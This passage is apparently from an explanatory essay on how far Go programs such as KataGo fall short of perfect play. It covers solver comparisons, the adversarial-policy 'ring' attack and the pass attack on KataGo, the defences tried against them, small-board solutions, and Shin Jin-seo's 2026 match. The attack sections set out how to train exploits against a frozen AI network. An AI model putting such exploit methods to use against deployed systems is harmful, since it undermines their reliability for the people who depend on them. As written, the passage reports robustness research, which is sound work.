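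KataGo could also win without finding the most valuable move. In some positions, the solver can identify a move that gains at least as much as any other, whatever the rest of the board looks like. In the simplified problems where such a move existed, the strong network with 100 visits always kept the best possible result but chose one of these moves only 74% of the time. As with slow wins in Connect Four, the same play scores much lower under a stricter definition of "best".

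Finally, Husna and Müller had KataGo play winning positions to the end against the solver, using the strong network and 500 visits per move. It won every game from the simplified problems and 90.8% of those from the perfectly played endgames. Each loss involved at least one mistake that gave up a forced win. Even a small error rate per move can produce this many losses. A player with a 1.7% chance of going wrong on each of six moves would lose about 10% of its games.

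These losses show that KataGo wasn't an expert in Zhou and Riis's sense. They don't settle whether it was a champion, because its games from an empty board might never reach such positions.

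## How can weak players beat superhuman Go programs?

KataGo also loses games that start from an empty board, and can lose them to an opponent that plays like a beginner. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a setting far stronger than any human, but human amateurs easily beat the program.

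### Training against a frozen opponent

Wang and colleagues kept KataGo's network fixed and trained a second program, the *adversary*, on games against it. Because KataGo did not change, this was a single-agent task in which the adversary learned an approximate best response to KataGo.

The training resembled AlphaZero's, but the adversary learned only from its own moves, because copying KataGo's moves would have taught it to play like KataGo. In ordinary self-play, the search predicts the opponent's moves as if the program itself were choosing them. The adversary's search instead predicted each reply by running KataGo's network on the position, which it could do for any position without access to the network's weights.

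The adversary began with random weights and would have lost every game against a strong opponent. It therefore first played an early version from KataGo's public training history and moved on to a stronger one whenever it won more than half its games. After it reached the newest version, Wang and colleagues gradually increased KataGo's search to 131,072 visits per move and raised the required win rate to 75%.

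All this took about 14% of the computing power that had gone into training KataGo. The adversary learned from about 1 million games, compared with KataGo's 57 million. In the final tests it used 600 visits per move:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone, no search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

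Wang and colleagues estimate that this version of KataGo is superhuman from about 128 visits. With 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

The same adversary also won some games against two other superhuman programs that it had not trained against. It beat Leela Zero in 8 of 132 games and ELF OpenGo in 5 of 142, even though its search predicted their replies with a model of KataGo.

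A person can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that was the strongest on the KGS Go server at the time. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a lead so large that a human professional who had it would almost never lose to anyone.

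### A group that forms a ring

In Go, stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its *liberties*. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. An *eye* is an empty point that a group surrounds. A group with two eyes is safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once.

The adversary first places a small group that looks dead and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a closed ring. It then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. Finally, it fills the ring's last liberties and captures it, which is usually enough to decide the game because the ring is so large.

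In one game that Pelrine analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The adversary set up the inner group on move 20, began the encirclement on move 74 and completed the trap on move 189. Until then, KataGo could have saved its ring and won by a huge margin with moves that a player with only a few months' experience might have found. In games like this, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

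Wang and colleagues report a hypothesis from David Wu, KataGo's creator. To judge whether a group is safe, the network has to combine information from all the group's stones, and this information spreads from each point to its neighbours. This works well along a line of stones, but around a ring the information returns to its starting point, and the network can't distinguish it from new information. The network might then count a ring's three liberties as six after two laps and nine after three, and so judge a group in serious danger to be very safe.

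Rings also break a rule of thumb about eyes, which Wu describes in the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. An eye is usually false, meaning that it won't protect the group, if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. The stones around such an eye normally belong to separate parts of the group, and the opponent can capture one part. In a ring, however, both parts can border both eyes, so neither runs out of liberties and two eyes that look false keep the group alive. This shape sometimes confuses people too, but they usually understand it once someone explains it. A network trained on few rings applies what it learned from ordinary groups. Wu adds that nobody is entirely sure why networks make these mistakes.

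An experiment by Wang and colleagues supports the idea that the ring itself causes the errors. They took a position from a real game and changed the colour of one stone, which broke the ring but changed the score by at most one point and didn't affect the best moves. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

### Why more search only helps a little

Search can correct the network's mistake if it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture. Wang and colleagues examined ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them.

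The adversary set longer traps against deeper search. In games that an earlier version won against KataGo with less search, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to prevent it. For the final version against KataGo with 10 million visits, the average was 8.4. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo 1 billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost with 1 million visits per move, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

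### A beginner with a champion's rating

The adversary wins despite being weak at Go. A novice on the team beat it as both Black and White. It played more than 2,300 games against the public on KGS, where it ranked at around 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

This result doesn't fit on a single scale of playing strength. On the Elo scale, a player who wins 97.3% of games against an opponent should be rated about 620 points higher. Later estimates put KataGo with 4,096 visits at about 5,100, so the adversary's results against it imply a rating above 5,700. The highest rating any human had reached by May 2024 was 3,877. Tony Wang, the paper's first author, pointed out in an online discussion that even the few wins against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo would imply at least the strength of a top professional. He added that he beats the adversary himself, although he is a weak amateur.

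Elo ratings assume that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A will beat C even more often. Here the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the amateur, and the amateur beats the adversary, as in rock-paper-scissors. Some researchers had argued that such cycles become rarer among stronger players in games like Go. KataGo's case shows that they can still occur when one player is far above human level. A perfect player cannot be part of such a cycle, because no opponent can outscore it when they play each colour equally often.

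A rating predicts results well only against opponents like those used to calculate it. KataGo's rating comes from games against players who try to play good Go, and they rarely build rings of stones.

### Three attempts at a defence

If KataGo loses because it has too little experience with rings, adding them to its training games is an obvious remedy. In December 2022 Wu began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with the attack under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 400 games against a new version of KataGo that used search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks. The retrained adversary won 47% of 400 games against the same version with 4,096 visits, again by capturing rings.

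Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two others. They trained new adversaries against each defended program:

| Defended program | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins at 65,536 visits | Adversary's training as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo with ring positions, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
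| KataGo with ring positions, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| New program with a vision transformer | – | 78% | 467% |

The visit counts are for the defended program, and the adversaries always used 600 visits. The shares include the training of the earlier adversaries from which the new ones started.

Training on ring positions defended KataGo well against attacks it had already met. One adversary had won 65% of its games against the December version. After Wu added positions from that adversary to the training, it won only 3% against the May version at the same search level. But a new adversary then won 75%. *Beyond the Board* (2024), FAR AI's summary of the research, concludes that KataGo's defences are "still incomplete".

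Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use rings. The adversary gets KataGo to sacrifice two stones needlessly in a place where KataGo would normally capture one back. Superko forbids the recapture, and a group that had looked dead survives. KataGo's network receives a list of the moves that superko forbids, but KataGo made the sacrifice anyway. This attack won 91% of games against the December version with 512 visits, but it became much less effective with more search. It won none of 200 games against the May version, which had trained on the attack.

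For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, the final KataGo lost only a few games to the adversaries it had trained against. But the ninth adversary, which it hadn't trained against, won 42% of games even when KataGo searched with 65,536 visits.

All nine adversaries captured rings. The stones inside the rings formed different shapes, and each new shape got past a defence trained against the previous ones. A human who can stop one of these attacks can almost certainly stop them all.

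The repeated training did make KataGo harder to attack. Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary from an early starting point, without access to the intermediate versions. It won 81% of games against the final version at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Training the adversaries also took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders over the nine rounds.

KataGo uses a *convolutional* network, in which most layers combine information only from neighbouring points. If rings are hard to judge because information has to travel around them step by step, a network that can connect distant points directly might do better. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a *vision transformer*, which divides the board into small patches and lets each patch use information from all the others in a single layer. The program learned entirely from its own games. With 65,536 visits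 it reached about the level of a top human professional and won two of three games against professionals.

The program was vulnerable to the same attack. An adversary trained against it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, and Pelrine beat it at that level without a computer's help. The adversary's training took more compute in total than the program's because the program had trained only briefly, but the extra training needed for this attack took less compute than training the program.

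The transformer also made mistakes on small boards, where information has a shorter distance to travel. In one 11×11 position that Black was winning, it gave White a 79.9% chance of winning with 512 visits. When Tseng and colleagues changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, the program also judged the original position correctly.

This makes it unlikely that convolution alone is the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only faces an opponent that plays the same way gains little from exploring unusual positions. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

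In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but he still considers the underlying problem unsolved. Rings can differ in size, the number and kind of their liberties, their eyes and the groups that fight with them. The number of combinations is enormous, so the network may still get some wrong however many examples Wu adds. The latest version that Tseng and colleagues tested is from May 2024, and they didn't test the larger networks that KataGo's developers began to release that month.

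### Did the adversary win fairly?

Before finding the ring attack, Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that beat KataGo in a way many Go players found unconvincing. The adversary took one corner and scattered stones through the rest of the board, which KataGo controlled. KataGo, apparently far ahead, passed, and the adversary passed too, which ended the game. Human players would have agreed to remove the scattered stones as hopeless, and KataGo would have won. But under the match rules, the stones stayed on the board and KataGo got no points for the territory around them.

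Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under these rules and that they had configured it to use them. They had also switched off its optional features for playing by human conventions. KataGo lost 247 of 250 sampled games, although its estimated chance of winning after its last move was always above 99.5%. So these were real mistakes in the game KataGo was playing, even if they are weak evidence of its skill at Go as people play it.

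The passing attack was also much weaker than the ring attack. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo's network playing without search but failed once KataGo used 32 visits per move. When Wang and colleagues prevented KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games. They then repeated the training against this protected version and found the ring attack, which wins by capturing stones and doesn't depend on how the players count territory.

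Another possible objection is that the adversary could run KataGo's network while it trained and played, which is like reading an opponent's mind. This would matter if we were measuring how often KataGo loses to a typical stranger. But a perfect player can't be exploited, even by an opponent who knows its policy. In the game with four stones, the first player can announce the winning strategy in advance and still win. Pelrine's wins also show that an attacker doesn't need access to the network during a game.

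Rings hardly ever arise in normal play, which helps explain why self-play didn't correct the mistake and why, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited it since KataGo's release in 2019. Such a rare weakness may not matter much to someone who uses KataGo to study ordinary games. But an opponent who wants a ring can usually get one. Even in the ten lost games that Pelrine examined, the adversary had always built a ring or come within one stone of it.

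### What the win rates measure

Each adversary gives a *lower bound* on KataGo's exploitability, because a best response would do at least as well. Suppose the adversary played each colour equally often. With 4,096 visits, KataGo's exploitability averaged over the two colours is then at least about

0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946

where the maximum is 1. With 10 million visits the estimate is 0.72 − 0.28 = 0.44, though it rests on only 50 games.

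The true exploitability could be higher, and a failed attack doesn't show that it is low. The original adversary won none of its 400 games against the version of KataGo from May 2023, but further training produced an adversary that could beat it. Attacks on the defended versions do take more computing than attacks on the original, as *Beyond the Board* notes, so the defences have made KataGo's weaknesses harder to find.

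These results show that KataGo does not play perfectly. In 50 games split evenly between the colours, a perfect player would lose at most 25, but KataGo lost 36 with 10 million visits. KataGo also lost 973 of 1,000 games. A perfect player could lose that many only if the adversary played almost all of them with the same colour, and Wang and colleagues tested the adversary with both.

None of this contradicts the convergence theorems, because KataGo's training was finite and used a neural network instead of a table.

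## How far from perfect are the best programs on Go boards too large to solve?

The ring attacks prove that KataGo's play isn't perfect, but we can't tell from them how often it makes mistakes in ordinary games. To count those mistakes we would need the true value of every position, which nobody can compute for a full-size board. The evidence is therefore indirect, and some of it is much weaker than it looks.

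### The boards researchers have solved

*Solving Go on small boards* (van der Werf, van den Herik and Uiterwijk, 2003) presented MIGOS, a program that solves every empty square board up to 5×5. On 5×5, Black opens in the centre and wins the whole board. Van der Werf and Winands (2009) then solved rectangular boards with up to 30 points, including 5×6. Previously published values for the larger rectangles came from human analysis, under rules that varied or were unspecified.

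Course notes from the University of Alberta point out that these proofs don't use positional superko, the ban on repeating whole-board positions. A different repetition rule makes a slightly different game, so its value needs its own proof. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (October 2026) gives one for the 5×5 board. After Black opens in the centre, White can pass or place a stone on one of five points, not counting rotations and reflections. Black wins in every case even with a komi of 24.5, which requires Black to take all 25 points. The searches for the five stone placements took about six minutes in total on a machine running 192 threads.

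The same paper proves that White wins on a 5×6 board with a komi of 4.5, whatever Black's first move is. Black can therefore finish at most 4 points ahead.

It is less clear whether 6×6 Go has been solved. Haque and colleagues list it among the boards that can be solved. But David Wu, KataGo's creator, says in the Go Magic interview that nobody has rigorously proved its value, and the Alberta notes list solving all the 6×6 openings as an open problem. According to the notes, a strong programmer could do it with existing methods, which may be what Haque and colleagues mean by "can be solved". A 6×6 board has about 177,000 times as many arrangements of stones as a 5×5 board, and a 7×7 board has about 280 billion times as many.

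Haque and colleagues also list 7×7 "killall Go", but this is a different game. Black places two stones on the first move and has to kill all of White's stones, while White wins by making one safe group. *Relevance-Zone Reduction in Game Solving* (2025) describes attempts to prove that White wins, as many Go experts believe. The solvers use a neural network trained like AlphaZero's, except that it estimates how large a proof will be instead of who will win. As in the proof for Othello, a bad estimate slows the proof but doesn't make it wrong.

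### KataGo on small boards

A few years ago Wu had KataGo analyse 7×7 and 8×8 boards, using at least two months of computing on a graphics processor. People had been trying to work out 7×7 since at least the 1990s, and KataGo confirmed many of their lines. It also found a surprising move, several moves into one variation, that gives Black one more point under Japanese rules than people had thought possible. It improved the result of some side variations by a point or two.

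These improvements show how easily skilled people can overlook something, even on a board with only 49 points. KataGo may also have missed something. Wu calls the 7×7 analysis a very strong program's "probably mostly accurate guess" and thinks a rigorous proof is probably beyond any existing computer.

KataGo's standard network wasn't good enough on 9×9 for Wu's purposes. It kept changing its preferred lines and finding refutations of its own earlier play. Each refutation, if correct, exposes a mistake in the earlier analysis. Wu spent a few more months training a network only on 9×9, including many positions that KataGo had misjudged, and used it to build a book of openings. The new network was much better, but the book still contains many doubtful evaluations.

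Wu tried something similar with a famous full-board problem, number 120 in *Igo Hatsuyōron*, a collection from the early 1700s. One side has a huge string of stones that the other could capture in a single move, but capturing it at the wrong time loses a larger fight. This is so rare in normal games that Wu calls an ordinarily trained program "basically hopeless" here. He trained KataGo on games that all began from this position, and within a week it was playing moves he hadn't seen in earlier analyses.

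Enthusiasts continued the training for months and checked the results by hand. By February 2022 their main line ran to 205 moves and left White one point ahead. People have since found further refinements, and both the accepted winner and the margin have changed. When the margin is one point, a single small mistake anywhere in the line can change the winner.

### What a 70% evaluation means

A reader of Wu's 9×9 book can easily reach a position where KataGo gives one side a 70% chance of winning. With a half-point komi and no voided games, that side's chance under perfect play is either 100% or 0%.

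The estimate can still be sensible. Suppose the network can't tell ten positions apart, and Black is winning in seven of them. Rating each at 70% for Black gives the right average, but the rating is off by 30 percentage points in those seven and by 70 in the other three. A 70% rating may also reflect likely mistakes, in a position that Black should win but that programs as strong as KataGo lose three times in ten.

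An uncertain estimate of this kind doesn't prove that the program will choose a bad move, because it only has to rate winning moves above losing ones. KataGo's losses to the ring attack show that a program can also choose bad moves when its estimates are confident.

If strong programs split their games from one position 70 to 30 in Black's favour, at least 30% of those games contain a mistake that changed the result. Either Black should win from that position and made a losing mistake in the 30% of games it lost, or White should win and made one in the 70% it lost.

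### When both colours win

Martin Müller, who presented Haque and colleagues' work, takes the fact that both colours win when strong programs play themselves as evidence that they aren't perfect. The trouble is that training games include deliberately random moves. Suppose a program would play perfectly without this randomness, and Black should win. If each of Black's first ten moves has a 5% chance of being a random losing move, Black gives up the win at least once in

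1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

of the games. White may hand the win back by a random move of its own, but White will also win many games. The record would then show wins for both colours even though the program makes no mistakes when it chooses its own moves. Training games at different values of komi would cause the same problem, because the colour that should win can change.

A cleaner test starts from a single position after the random moves have ended. The program plays it out many times at its best, with the same komi each time. If Black wins some of these games and White wins others, the program's own choices must include mistakes. A program without randomness would repeat the same game, so the test needs some variation, such as different amounts of search or two different programs that swap colours. Mixed results then prove only that at least one of the players is imperfect.

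Matches are better evidence than training games because programs normally add no exploratory noise when they are trying to win. AlphaZero played 100 games of Go against AlphaGo Zero, losing 19 as White and 21 as Black. If it played each colour 50 times, Black won 48 games and White won 52. Whichever colour wins under perfect play, at least 48 games therefore contained a mistake that changed the result.

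That is a lot of mistakes, but they may have been tiny. In a close game, giving up a single point can turn a win into a loss, which counts the same as a loss caused by losing a group of fifty stones. The result also concerns two programs from 2017, and later ones are stronger.

### Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul. Shin took Black and started with two stones on the board. This handicap and a time advantage were meant to give both sides roughly equal chances, according to Go Magic's course on the match, *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026).

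Shin had five hours per game, followed by 30-second overtime periods. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), had to stop computing while Shin was thinking. That newspaper valued the two stones at about 17 points. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) gave Shin's starting lead as 18.5 points, with a 99% chance of winning.

Shin nevertheless lost the first game, resigning after 245 moves, according to *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026). Shin won the second by 4.5 points. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) describes this as the first win by a professional against KataGo in an official game. Shin then won the third game by 11.5 points, and with it the match.

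Shin played to protect his lead. In the second game he chose an opening with a long, complicated sequence that settles a large area early and leaves KataGo less room to catch up, but he told reporters afterwards that he had thought he was losing at one point in the middle of the game. In the third he avoided fighting and concentrated on secure territory.

Before the match, most observers had expected KataGo to win, and it had beaten other professionals overwhelmingly at two stones. The result suggests that the gap between the best human and KataGo, at 20 seconds per move, is about two stones. Three games are too few to measure the gap more precisely, because a player with only a 25% chance of winning each game would still win at least two of the three about 16% of the time.

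We can learn much less from the match about how far KataGo is from perfect play. With two extra black stones, White almost certainly starts in a losing position, so a perfect player might have lost those two games as well. To show that KataGo made a losing mistake, we would have to find a winning position that it gave away. Shin's fear in the second game hints that there was one, but nobody can confirm it without a solver. The first game does count against Shin, who lost from a position that Black should almost certainly win.

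The points tell a similar story. If Shin started 17 to 18.5 points ahead, he lost a net 12.5 to 14 points in the second game and 5.5 to 7 in the third. But

net loss = points Shin gave away − points KataGo gave away

and only the difference shows up in the score. If KataGo gave away 3 points in the third game, Shin gave away between 8.5 and 10. If KataGo gave away 20, Shin gave away between 25.5 and 27. Both would produce the same final margin. A player who is ahead may also give up points on purpose to make the position safer, and the starting lead is itself an estimate, not a proved value.

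Go players have an old saying that a top professional would need about three stones to play against God. This is folklore that nobody has been able to test against a perfect player, and it dates from before professionals could study with programs like KataGo, which have changed how they play. We therefore can't reliably subtract Shin's two stones from these three and conclude that KataGo is one stone from perfection.

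### The case for a small gap

One can still reasonably argue that top programs come close to perfect play in ordinary games. The best evidence comes from chess, which is widely believed, though not proved, to be a draw with perfect play. In 2017, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish from the normal starting position, drawing 72 and winning 28. Today's top engines draw so often from balanced openings that tournament organisers commonly choose openings that favour one side to get some decisive games.

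If these programs regularly made mistakes that turned a drawn position into a lost one, and their opponents were good at exploiting them, fewer games would be drawn. A high draw rate is therefore evidence that such mistakes are rare, or at least hard for another top engine to exploit.

A high draw rate could mean either near-perfect play or mistakes that opponents fail to punish. Suppose one of the players makes a losing mistake in 20% of games, but the opponent exploits it only one time in ten and otherwise lets the game return to a draw. Then 2% of games are decisive and 98% are drawn, so the play looks nearly perfect. Programs trained in similar ways are especially likely to miss the same things, as Go programs did with rings of stones.

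Small mistakes also matter less in chess, where a player can often be a pawn down and still draw, so many inaccurate moves leave the true result unchanged. Go with a half-point komi has no draws, and a one-point slip in an even game can decide it. We therefore can't use high draw rates in chess to estimate how often a Go program makes a losing mistake.

Wu gives the most favourable expert estimate for Go itself. He guesses that on 9×9 the best programs, with specially trained networks and millions of simulations per move, probably play optimally most of the time, and that an all-knowing judge would find no real mistakes in many of their games. Even if he is right, and a program avoids losing mistakes in, say, 95% of its games as the winning colour, a perfect opponent would win the other 5% without trying to steer the play, and could win more by steering towards the program's mistakes.
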